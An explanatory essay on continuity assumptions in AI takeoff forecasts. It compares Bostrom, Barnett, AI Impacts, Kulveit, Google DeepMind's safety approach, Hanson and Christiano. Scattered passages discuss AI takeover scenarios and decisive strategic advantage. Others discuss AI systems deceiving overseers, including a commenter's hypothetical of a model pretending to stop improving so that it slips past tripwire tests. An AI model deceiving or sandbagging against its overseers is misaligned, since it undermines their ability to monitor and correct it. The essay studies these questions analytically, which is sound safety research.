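# Continuity Assumptions in Predictions of AI Takeoff

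## What takeoff forecasts predict and what continuity means in them

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. Some writers describe it in terms of AI's power instead. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, describes it as AI's growth from a minor influence on the world into an overwhelming one. The group adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are mostly vague.

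No AI takeoff has yet been completed, so every account of one is a forecast. Forecasters rely on past progress and therefore need a view on whether each gain will be close to what earlier gains suggested or whether a single advance could far exceed it. A *continuity assumption* is the assumption that a specified quantity changes without jumps relative to a specified variable, such as time, research effort or the amount of training a model receives.

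In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one. Duration mattered to him because a takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to respond and developers time to test slightly stronger systems one after another, while one lasting hours would allow neither.

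These categories need a start and a finish, and both are hard to define. Bostrom's finish is strong superintelligence, which Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) quotes as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". The start is harder to define because machines beat people at some tasks long before they match them at others, so there may be no date on which AI becomes "human-level". Other forecasters choose different endpoints. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff centres on computing power, starts from the point when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value. According to the essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expects about three years from there to 100%, and then significantly superhuman AI within another year. His forecast can therefore be accurately quoted as either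 "about three years" or "less than a year", depending on which period is meant.

### Arrival, speed and jumps

Three questions run together in much of the writing on takeoff:

- When will AI of roughly human ability arrive?
- How much calendar time will takeoff then need?
- Will there be a jump on the way, meaning one advance that lifts some measure far above its earlier trend?

The word "slow" has contributed a lot to the confusion between continuity and duration. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses "slow takeoff" for a pattern of economic growth in which large changes come before enormous ones, but many readers thought he meant that takeoff would take a long time. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term for causing this misreading. Its author, who had long made the same mistake, suspects that gradual progress would on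 average bring the end of takeoff sooner, because AI would start helping with AI research earlier.

A comment on that essay shows that the three answers need not go together, using a case in which takeoff is late and short but contains no jump. Suppose that progress requires only larger training runs, and that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10³³ computing operations while superintelligence needs 10³⁴. Takeoff comes late because both figures are huge. It is short because they differ by a factor of only about three, and developers might cross that gap in a year.

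Whether a takeoff is continuous and how long it lasts also matter for different reasons. A jump removes warning, because what comes just before it looks little like what comes after. A short takeoff can still come with warning but leave too little time for anyone to act on it. A long, gradual takeoff gives people time, though they may get used to each change and miss how much has changed overall.

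### Three meanings of "continuous"

In mathematics, a curve is continuous if it has no jumps, so the difference in height between two points shrinks to nothing as they get closer together. A continuous curve can still be very steep, as long as it has no sheer drop. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the face of Mount Everest as an example: points a millimetre apart differ little in height, but nobody would want to ski down it. Some of Barnett's readers objected to his use of "continuous" for this reason and preferred "gradual" or "incremental".

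The strict meaning of continuity is little help in answering questions about AI. Companies release models one at a time, so a graph of the best available score always moves in steps, even when progress is slow. And almost any event looks smooth when recorded at short enough intervals.

Barnett himself uses a looser definition in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), calling a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. His example is generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators that produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018. Barnett counts this rapid progress as continuous because each paper made small improvements on the one before and used more computing power. He adds that high-definition video from the same method in late 2019 would have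 surprised him.

He explains his definition by saying that no single project leaps far ahead of all the others. That is a second claim, because one company could make every advance in a field, each on schedule, and still leave its rivals far behind.

Extrapolation also depends on which past the forecaster uses, a more awkward problem that Barnett raises in his later catalogue. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so someone who extended the trend of the 1700s would have failed to predict the industrial revolution. But on a graph of world output over ten thousand years, the same period can look like part of a single accelerating curve, so whether it was continuous in Barnett's sense depends on which graph the forecaster uses.

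AI Impacts gives the third meaning in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). The group says a discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes a measure substantially above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to reach the same level. Progress is continuous in this sense if it contains no large jump.

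*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which sets out AI Impacts' procedure as of December 2019, works through a sum. A measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have really passed, so the jump is 95 years. In general,

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed.

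Because of the subtraction at the end, if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress in a day, the jump is zero. The graph rises almost vertically that day, but the new point lies on the continuation of the old trend.

Before doing any arithmetic, the researchers judge whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential, and from what date to measure it. They leave out points with fewer than two earlier readings. A high new point is weak evidence of a jump when the older data are sparse or erratic, so they call a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. They also exclude measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters, because the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress, which is uninformative.

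### A jump and a change of slope

A jump differs from a *change of slope*, which is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress with no jump in the level. In a hypothetical example, scores on a test of AI ability rise by 5 points a year and reach 65 in year 3. If there is a jump, a new system adds 15 points at once just after the year 3 score, and progress then continues at 5 points a year. If there is a change of slope, no system stands out, but scores rise by 10 points a year from year 3 onward.

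| Year | Score with a jump | Score with a change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 85 | 75 |
| 5 | 90 | 85 |
| 6 | 95 | 95 |

The 15-point advance is a jump of three years, because the old rate would have needed three years to produce it.

Now suppose that someone tests AI only in years 0, 3 and 6. The readings are 50, 65 and 95 on both paths. At the earlier rate of 5 points a year, the last 30 points would have taken six years. They took three, so AI Impacts' formula puts the last reading three years early on both paths. Nobody can tell from these data whether one system produced the gain or the whole field sped up.

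More frequent tests distinguish the changed slope from the real jump. With yearly readings, the changed slope first appears as a surplus of one year (two years' progress in one). With monthly readings, the surplus is one month. It keeps shrinking as the readings get closer together, while the real jump stays at three years regardless of how often the tests are run. AI Impacts generally starts a new trend after two surprising points in a row, but not after only one.

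The difference matters most to someone forecasting from year 6, when the scores are equal. By year 10 the path with the jump reaches 115 and the faster path reaches 135, because the jump raised the score only once while the steeper slope adds more every year. The change of slope also shows where the looser meanings of "continuous" differ. A forecaster in year 3 who extended the old trend would have expected only 80 in year 6, so the change of slope breaks continuity in Barnett's sense, although no single advance was large. Some writers call an abrupt change of slope a discontinuity, so people can argue without noticing at first that they are using the word differently.

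Whether a jump is reported also depends on its size. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial only if it puts a technology at least ten years ahead of its trend, and large only at a hundred years, so it would not report the three-year jump. It also doesn't report the chess program that put computer chess a bit over five years ahead of its trend in 2007. Those thresholds suit a search through centuries of technologies such as ships and bridges, but they are coarse for AI. Davidson's entire path from 20% of jobs to 100% takes about three years, and a jump of that size could matter a great deal.

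### The choice of measure and axis

We can't say whether AI progress is continuous without specifying both axes of the graph. The same invention can be a jump on one measure and not on another. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that nuclear weapons brought about seven thousand years of progress, at the previous rate, in explosive energy per unit of weight. On weaker evidence, it found that they brought no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

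The choice of horizontal axis can make as much difference. Suppose the invented test score rises by 5 points whenever developers double the computing power they use in training, which they normally do once a year. If one company then pays for three doublings at once, its system scores 15 points higher. That is a three-year jump on a graph of scores over time, but the system is still on the trend line when scores are plotted against computing power. The claim that AI improves smoothly with computing power and the claim that AI could jump next year may therefore both be right, provided that spending can jump.

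Economic measures also lag behind AI progress. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson separates a takeoff in capabilities, which is how quickly AI improves, from a takeoff in impact, which is how quickly its effects on some part of the world grow. Impact depends far more than capabilities do on deployment decisions and on bottlenecks elsewhere. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that the two can look quite different even without such obstacles. Suppose AI produces 1 unit of an economy's 100, and its output triples every year while the rest stays constant. Total output goes from 100 to 102, 108, 126, 180 and 342. AI's output grows at a constant rate, but the whole economy's growth rises from 2% in the first year to 90% in the fifth, so anyone watching only total output would see very little change for two years and then a sudden acceleration.

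### Why fast does not mean discontinuous

The speed of a takeoff is how steep the progress curve is, and a jump is a break in that curve. If takeoff on the invented test runs from 100 points to 200, it takes twenty years at 5 points a year. With a 15-point jump in the middle, it still takes seventeen years, which in Bostrom's terms is closer to slow than to fast. If there is no jump but the pace of progress doubles smoothly every year, so that the yearly gains are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 points, takeoff takes less than four and a half years, and no system along the way stands out from the ones just before it.

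Self-improvement is the usual reason for expecting a steep curve. If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results speeds it up further. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could seem much like one to people living through it. Barnett similarly points out that exponential growth is common in ordinary economies and does not amount to a jump. He also argues that a large gap in power can arise without a jump, since European states conquered much of the world with rifles that had been getting slightly better every decade.

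So a forecaster can reject jumps and still expect a very fast takeoff. Many people on both sides of the argument agree that progress will be extremely quick once AI matches people at everything, including AI research. They disagree mainly about the period before that. If AI that is somewhat worse than a human researcher already speeds up research somewhat, the acceleration starts early and the world has changed a good deal by the time AI matches people. A jump requires something more, such as a threshold below which self-improvement stalls and just above which it keeps going.

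## The separate assumptions grouped under continuity

A forecaster can expect some features of AI to jump and others to change smoothly. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit traces much of the disagreement in his field to these expectations. He starts with the example of two cliffs, one a true step and the other a very steep slope.

Kulveit claims that intuitions about which kind of discontinuity lies ahead are among "the few top principal components underlying all disagreements about AI safety". In statistics, a principal component is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many measurements. If he is right, we can guess a researcher's views on many other questions from what she thinks about jumps in one area.

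People who expect a true step, he writes, tend to sort AI systems into two boxes. His table runs roughly as follows, where an "aligned" system is one that pursues the aims its developers intended:

| Before the cliff | After the cliff |
|---|---|
| Systems that cannot reason far outside their training data | Systems whose abilities carry over to distant subjects |
| Weak systems that will not kill anyone but cannot help with alignment either | Strong systems that could help with alignment but will kill people by default if unaligned |
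| Systems that may have bad aims but are poor at hiding them | Systems that understand their overseers well enough to deceive them unnoticed |
| Actions with limited effect | "Pivotal acts", single actions drastic enough to end the danger from uncontrolled AI |

If AI systems are either weak or strong, with nothing in between, developers can learn little about the strong ones from trends and safety methods that apply to the weak ones. Under the continuity assumption, there will also be intermediate systems, such as one that reasons generally but within tight limits, or one that tries to deceive people but does it badly. Developers can then practise on these systems, and perhaps use one they have aligned to help align a slightly stronger successor.

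In the comments under his essay, Kulveit wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that takeoff will be sudden, likes to argue against the economist Robin Hanson, who expects gradual change. But Kulveit considered continuity assumptions a "much broader category than Robin's views". His example was whether researchers can learn important things about alignment from systems well short of AGI, which has little to do with the speed of takeoff.

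He never listed all the assumptions grouped under continuity. There are at least eight, some from his essay and some from other writers on forecasting.

### Ability against inputs, time and training

The assumption of smooth *ability against inputs* is that AI's general ability increases without jumps as developers add computing power, research effort and data. The assumption would be false if, for example, a company spent about as much on a new model as on its last one, and the last model could draft an office worker's emails but the new one could do that worker's whole job and most other office jobs.

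Smooth *ability against calendar time* means the best AI available on one date is never far better than the best available shortly before. In the earlier example, the company that paid for three doublings of computing power at once violated this assumption but not the first.

Another assumption concerns *ability during one training run*. Developers train a model through many small adjustments, and they can save and test copies along the way. The assumption is that copies saved close together have similar abilities. It would be false if the copy saved after adjustment 80,000 were hopeless at most tasks and the next copy, saved one adjustment later, were expert at them. Kulveit imagines a developer who keeps testing a large model on "tripwires", tasks that give it a chance to deceive its overseers. If this assumption holds, no single adjustment turns a hopeless deceiver into one that can defeat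 everybody, so the developer has time to notice the change and stop.

One commenter challenged this argument with a hypothetical in which someone invents a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow. Training takes the system to the level of a preschool child in the first 24 hours and to superintelligence in the next 24. The commenter could not see how it would help anyone that this training was smooth. Kulveit replied that the developer still chooses whether to continue after the first day, and might have good oversight in place because an earlier, smaller disaster had frightened people. Another reader objected that a system with bad aims might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level until it was far stronger. Kulveit's reply depends on frequent tests and a developer willing to act on them, and this kind of deception could make those tests unreliable.

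### Generality and particular abilities

*Generality* is how far a system's competence extends beyond the tasks it was trained on, and the continuity assumption is that this range widens gradually. A system would violate the assumption if, after years of being good at mathematics and little else, it got slightly more training and turned out to be good at biology, law and persuasion as well. People who expect this often suppose that general reasoning has a core, which a system either has or lacks. The idea is somewhat plausible, because forming a hypothesis, noticing an anomaly and choosing the next experiment are much the same in physics as in biology, so a system that learned to do them properly in one science might not need to learn them again for the other.

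A separate assumption is that *particular dangerous abilities*, such as deception or hacking, each pass through recognisably poor versions before becoming formidable. Kulveit calls systems that are still poor at deception "proto-deceptive". The assumption would be false if every model up to a certain date were caught whenever it lied and the next model fooled all its examiners.

### Adoption, rivals and safety methods

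The assumption about *economic effect and adoption* is that the use of AI, and its effect on output and jobs, grows without jumps. This can be true or false whether or not AI ability jumps. For example, if a government lifted a ban on AI doctors and most clinics switched to them within the month, adoption would jump even though no AI had improved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. It also treats how fast AI gains ability and how fast the economy adopts it as separate disputes.

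AI researchers in the large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite expected adoption to lag far behind ability. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same question can move answers by ten to fifteen years, which is too little to explain the gap. I would still be wary of the exact figure, because the median for full automation was 2164 in the previous survey.

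Continuity in *the gap between leading developers* means that no project suddenly pulls far ahead of the rest. A project that found a secret method and went from three months ahead to ten years ahead in a week would violate this assumption. The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun thinks such a jump won't happen. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) extracts his reasoning from a podcast interview: breakthroughs spread through the industry quickly, so no single actor gets a lasting decisive advantage.

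The last assumption, *the transfer of safety methods*, is that a method which works on one system will work nearly as well on a slightly stronger one. A commenter on Kulveit's essay explained how this could fail even if ability rises very smoothly. In this scenario, the model a company released yesterday is just short of being able to kill everyone, and today's slightly better model is able to. Today's model never had a real opportunity to do so during training, so nobody has seen how it behaves when it has one. The small gain in ability has created a large difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

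Kulveit answered that no single AI could yet kill everyone, and that people might steer towards a future in which none ever could. The commenter thought this unlikely to succeed, because defences would have to keep up with nanotechnology, engineered plagues, attacks on power grids and much else, and the people building them would have to obey laws that an uncontrolled AI could ignore. The disagreement had therefore moved to whether defence can keep pace with attack, and knowing whether AI progress is smooth would not settle that.

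### Google DeepMind's approximate continuity assumption

Few developers have written down which of these assumptions they rely on. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) did so for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their "approximate continuity assumption" is that general AI capabilities "will scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with the availability of computation, research and development effort, and data. They expect no large discontinuous jumps relative to those inputs. They do not make "any such assumption on the rate of AI progress with respect to ...", because they think AI might speed up its own development.

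A footnote also counts sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, even if the curve never strictly breaks, but only if the acceleration is relative to inputs.

Google DeepMind's plan allows for some sudden improvements, provided that they are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, that each is limited to a narrow ability, and that none takes a model from complete inability to reliable performance in one step. The plan's reason for requiring narrowness is that real tasks need many abilities, so a model will be held back by whatever it still does badly. The plan therefore also depends on some continuity in generality. It also depends on safety methods transferring from one generation of models to the next, since the stated benefit of assuming continuity is that developers can test their methods on each generation and correct them before the next.

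The first of four claims supporting the assumption is that large jumps are rare wherever people put great effort into improving something. Shah and colleagues reason that a big research field splits into many smaller problems. Some of these are complements, meaning that progress needs all of them, so when one is solved, the others become the bottleneck. Others are substitutes, meaning that overall progress is the sum of many contributions, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. Researchers also tend to pick the easiest gains first, which leaves fewer large ones for later. Shah and colleagues also cite a historical search for jumps in other technologies, which found some very large ones but a low base rate.

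This argument applies to work within an established approach. Shah and colleagues accept that a new paradigm could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, and that they would then have to rethink their whole plan. Someone who expects AGI to come from a new kind of system can therefore agree with nearly everything in the first claim and still expect a jump.

Their second claim is that general capabilities, as measured by broad collections of tests, have not shown large sudden jumps. The evidence they cite varies in precision. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model they were predicting. Owen (2024) extrapolated scores on two broad tests through a tenfold increase in computing power and found that his predictions could be off by up to 20 percentage points. A model forecast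 to score 50% could therefore score 70%, so results described as "predictable" can still differ considerably from the forecast.

The third claim is that scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but almost never from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling. The fourth is that specific proposals for how a future jump might happen seem unlikely. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing of these proposals. Many new abilities might arrive together once reasoning reaches some level of coherence. They reply that other technologies also have thresholds, yet jumps in those technologies are rare. This reply relies on the same historical record as their first claim, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

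They call the overall evidence "relatively robust", which seems fair for the relationship between inputs and ability within the current approach. But they also raise an awkward case, in which someone outside the developer finds a new way to get more out of a model already on the market. Many users would then have abilities that no safety test had covered, even though the developer had trained nothing new.

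### How automated research changes the curve

An invented example shows how ability can stay continuous against inputs while its rate against time changes abruptly. Suppose that AI ability rises by one unit every time research effort doubles. With effort starting at 1,

ability = log₂(research effort).

For three years effort doubles once a year. Then AI takes over the research, and effort doubles every month.

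| Year | Research effort | Ability | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 134,217,728 | 27 | 12 |

No real research programme could keep growing at that rate for long, but the logic does not depend on the size of the numbers. A plot of ability against effort shows a gain of one unit per doubling throughout the table, while a plot of ability against time shows gains rising from 1 unit a year to 12.

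Shah and colleagues see "a significant chance" of a large jump in AI capabilities with respect to time if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research. They argue that their continuity assumption would still hold, because the jump would come from an acceleration in the inputs.

In the stricter terms used so far, the table shows a change of slope, although yearly readings make year 4 look like a jump of eleven years. A true jump against time requires a jump in effort, which could happen if a company switched on a huge number of AI researchers overnight.

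This depends on counting the AI's work as research effort. If the forecaster counts only human researchers, effort stays at 8 from year 3 onwards while ability climbs from 3 to 27, and the curve of ability against effort goes straight up. A commenter on Kulveit's essay similarly argued that once a system can improve itself, its abilities may rise sharply while the computing power it runs on stays constant. Someone who chooses the inputs after the event can nearly always find a smooth curve, so the assumption is a prediction only if the forecaster fixes the inputs beforehand.

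The speedup in this example also affects safety testing. A company that tests its models every three months sees a quarter of a unit of new ability between tests during the slow years, and three units after automation. To keep testing every quarter of a unit, it must test about every eight days. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work. Progress that looks sudden in calendar time would then look more gradual relative to the amount of thought that went into preparing for it.

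### Which assumptions follow from which

If ability increases smoothly with inputs, and inputs grow smoothly over time, then ability increases smoothly over time. This argument depends on both premises, and the second is false if spending rises suddenly. Ability can also increase smoothly over time without increasing smoothly with inputs. The self-improving system on constant computing power, for example, can improve smoothly from hour to hour while its ability goes straight up on a graph against computing power.

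We can infer little about how long progress takes from the smoothness of a training run, as the 48-hour case shows. Even in ordinary development, the public sees only the finished model, so many small improvements can reach the market as one large one.

A measure of broad ability can average many particular abilities, so a sudden jump in one may barely change it. For example, a score might average 100 tests, one of which measures deception. If a new model's result on that test rises from 0 to 90%, the average rises by 0.9 points, which hardly anyone would notice. But if results on 60 of the tests suddenly rise from 10% to 70%, the average rises by 36 points.

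So a smooth average is decent evidence against sudden generality, if the tests cover subjects far from the training data, but almost no evidence against sudden deception. If each of the 100 abilities improves without jumps, however, the average must too.

Adoption may jump even when ability does not, because buyers switch only once a threshold is crossed. Suppose an AI service costs $30 an hour and gets $2 cheaper every year, while the workers it could replace cost $21. Employers have no reason to switch in year 4, when the service costs $22. If they all pay the same wage and can switch freely, they all switch in year 5, when it costs $20. If wages range from $12 to $30, the same fall in price spreads the change over nine years. A jump in ability can also take a long time to affect the economy, because customers may have to wait for existing contracts to end and for regulators to give approval.

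The size of one developer's lead over another is also a separate question from whether progress jumps. If the inventor of an advance publishes it the same week, every company may improve at once, so a jump at the frontier need not open a gap. The lead can also grow while progress stays smooth. In the example of automated research, a rival six months behind trails by half a unit of ability in the slow years. If both companies automate and the rival stays six months behind, it soon trails by six units.

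Smooth growth in ability helps developers by giving them intermediate systems on which to test safety methods. Those methods may still fail when a small gain in ability opens up a new kind of opportunity, so separate evidence is needed that they transfer to more capable systems.

### Whether people hold the assumptions together

Kulveit says that assumptions about different variables are in principle unrelated but strongly correlated in practice. The claim that they are unrelated in principle is nearly right, because in most of the pairs above one assumption can coherently hold while the other fails. However, a jump in generality forces a jump in any sufficiently broad measure of ability.

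For the second half, Kulveit offers his impression of the field. He paraphrases Yudkowsky's side as "assuming discontinuities at every level", both in the training of a single system and in the search for new kinds of system. The commenter he was answering had described that side more carefully, saying its members expect that people will be able to draw some smooth curves through the arrival of AGI afterwards, but not the curves that matter most in practice, and not ones anybody could have picked out in advance. Kulveit agrees that he, in turn, expects jumps in some quantities, mostly ones that nobody cares about.

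Google DeepMind's position is a partial counterexample to Kulveit's view that people tend to hold these assumptions together. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities improve smoothly as inputs increase, but decline to assume that they improve smoothly over time. But they accept the related assumptions about generality and safety methods along with the first, much as Kulveit would predict.

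Kulveit guesses that the assumptions cluster because the intuitions behind them come more from how people do mathematics than from observations of the world, and because clever people can reinterpret most new observations to fit those intuitions. He cites Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had discussed these matters for years and in late 2021 still seemed to have made very little progress on this point.

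The correlation may have a simpler explanation. Someone who believes that general reasoning is an invention that either works or doesn't will expect generality to arrive suddenly, and will infer several other jumps from that. Her answers would correlate even if she had no general preference for jumps. The distinction matters in practice because evidence about how reasoning develops in AI systems could change her belief, but presumably wouldn't change a mathematical temperament.

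Kulveit also claims that once people assume a jump in one important variable, they can often extend the assumption to others, until they are thinking in two categories instead of along several scales. This is sometimes justified. If deceiving people draws mainly on general reasoning, a jump in generality is a good reason to expect a jump in deception. But predicting that one company will then be far ahead of the world also requires assuming that it keeps its method secret, and predicting a jump in the economy requires assuming that customers can adopt the system quickly. These assumptions may be true, but each needs its own argument. People who expect smooth change can make a similar mistake, for instance by expecting plenty of warning about deception because average scores change smoothly.

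Koçak and colleagues studied disagreements about AI among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break down what guests said in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 into conclusions and supporting premises. On existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for where their arguments became incompatible. They called a disagreement a root if it did not depend on any other.

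About 40% of the roots were causal claims, about 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about current facts, and 11% were about values. This fits Kulveit's thesis, since continuity assumptions are forecasts or causal claims.

LeCun expects developers to manage AI's dangers through gradual improvement and countermeasures, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues traced their dispute to three roots. One was whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four further disagreements derived from it. The other two concerned recovery from disaster: whether many well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of threats being met with countermeasures applies when there is no second chance.

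In the existential risk debate as a whole, the researchers described the main divide as design against emergence, meaning whether AI is an artifact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour or a process that develops in ways they cannot foresee. The optimists' answers included gradual progress and the argument that AI lacks the evolved drives that would make it hostile. The researchers named "continuity versus rupture" as the central divide in the debate about jobs, where it meant whether new work will replace lost work as it has in the past. Someone could expect a rupture in the labour market and still expect AI ability to improve very smoothly.

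This is weak support for a component underlying *all* disagreements about AI safety. The evidence also comes from one podcast, and language models supplied many of the premises that speakers left unstated, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. Koçak and colleagues compared arguments between people and did not measure whether people's views on generality, deception, adoption and the other assumptions correlate. Testing Kulveit's claim directly would require asking the same group of people about each assumption separately and measuring how strongly their answers correlate.

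## Hanson, Christiano and others who expect gradual change, and where they differ

Without such a survey, we can roughly check whether people hold these assumptions together by looking at the published work of the best-known gradualists. They disagree about a good deal, including which quantity they expect to change gradually.

### Hanson on small innovations and sudden growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for gradual change in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and has returned to the subject many times. He finds it plausible that machines will eventually outdo people at almost every mental task. But in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014) ("foom" is the debaters' word for an AI's sudden leap in power through self-improvement), he explained that he doubts there will be a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's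 resources builds a machine that at first usually loses to a single person with ordinary tools, but within weeks can take over the world.

Hanson views intelligence as roughly an average of ability across many mental tasks, and he argues that doing well at those tasks takes a large stock of particular knowledge, tools and tricks. Firms and countries have become productive in much the same way, mainly through many small innovations that are each useful in only a few places. Large innovations are rare and usually need years of small improvements before they are useful. He concludes that a project that discovered a better design for AI would still have to gather most of what makes an AI useful.

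A single project would also have trouble staying ahead. Firms copy products, hire one another's staff and buy components from shared suppliers, so other people invented most of what any one firm uses. A project that did 1% of the world's useful AI research in complete isolation would need researchers 99 times as productive as everyone else's just to match the rest of the field. Self-improving AI might make its researchers more productive, but everyone else will be using AI too.

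The calculation depends heavily on that 1%. Hanson was thinking of an economy with many competitors, but a handful of companies now train the most capable models. A company that did a quarter of the field's useful research would need to be only three times as productive as the others to match them all combined.

Hanson's work on economic history makes him much less of a gradualist about growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he studied estimates of world output over two million years and found that three exponential modes of growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, fitted them well. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, 1,000 years under farming and 15 years under industry. He drew the weak inference that another mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days.

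The round numbers give slightly slower growth. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 at the first transition and about 67 at the second, and dividing 15 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of three to twelve weeks. This estimate rests on only two transitions, and any figure for Stone Age output involves a lot of guesswork. Hanson also found that the industrial revolution was the smoother transition, because industry worked alongside farming, whereas farming had replaced hunting.

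Such a transition would enormously increase the growth rate of the whole economy, though it would not require a jump in the level of output. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines that the new growth mode comes from software copies of human brains, and that output then doubles about once a month. Many firms own and rent out these copies, so no single project pulls far ahead of the others, even though the world changes at a bewildering speed.

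Hanson based his timetable on asking AI researchers how far their own specialties had moved towards human ability over the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, which implied that going all the way would take two to four centuries. That looks like a very poor forecast in 2026, but his argument about how innovations spread doesn't depend on it.

### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

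Paul Christiano succeeded Hanson as the leading gradualist with his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. He deliberately left out much of Hanson's economics. When a reader asked how their views compared, Christiano said he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as those about AI being messy and having lots of parts, and thought they distracted from the strongest argument.

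That argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, because a crude version of something is easier to build than a good one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better AI would bring. If both premises are true, incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

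Christiano expected that AI would be able to make the world economy grow by perhaps 50% a year before it could make it grow by 100%. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years, rather than months or decades. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

Christiano thought the best argument against gradual change was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Humans can build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees can't, even though their brains have much in common. If an AI just short of AGI were as little use to the economy as a chimpanzee, the first AGI would come as a shock. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their usefulness or their ability to do science, and traits that aren't being optimised can change very quickly as a side effect. AI companies try to make every model as useful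 as they can, so usefulness should rise more steadily. He thought that a chimpanzee-level AI built this way would be nothing like a real chimpanzee, and that in the world of 2018 it would almost certainly have given its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

He answered several other arguments by pointing to an earlier, cruder system. If AGI can improve itself, a cruder AGI can improve itself more slowly. If scaling up a model would produce a leap, somebody will first train a smaller one. If AGI is quick to deploy because it needs little adapting to each job, a cruder AGI will take somewhat longer to deploy, but less time than today's AI. He allowed for a threshold of generality beyond which a system's abilities improve radically, but expected AI to cross it well before AI could transform the world.

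These replies rely on the second premise, that slightly worse technology has only slightly less effect, and this is often false. For example, a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river carries no traffic. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception in the historical record, and much of the debate in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) was about whether AI would be another. The premise is most plausible for products with many different users, because some of them can usually use a crude version. It's less plausible for a task such as deceiving an overseer, where a system that succeeds 95% of the time may still get caught.

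The disagreement affects how people should prepare. Christiano pictured governments and developers making decisions about AGI after AI had already upended the economy. His opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave fast takeoff a probability of about one third at the time of his debate with Yudkowsky.

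### Slow takeoff in numbers

Christiano also gave a testable definition of *slow takeoff*, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts quotes a companion forecast that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling.

If output doubles in n years at a steady rate, then

yearly growth = 2^(1/n) − 1.

To double in four years, output has to grow by an average of about 19% a year. Doubling in eight years takes about 9% a year, and doubling in two takes about 41%. At 3% a year, output takes over 23 years to double, so "slow" takeoff includes four years in which the world economy grows at about six times that rate. The growth doesn't have to be even. Four years at 5%, 12%, 25% and 37% would also double output.

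Christiano chose output as his measure because he thought it a good indicator of other transformative effects, including large military advantages. It is also a broad measure with a long history to compare against.

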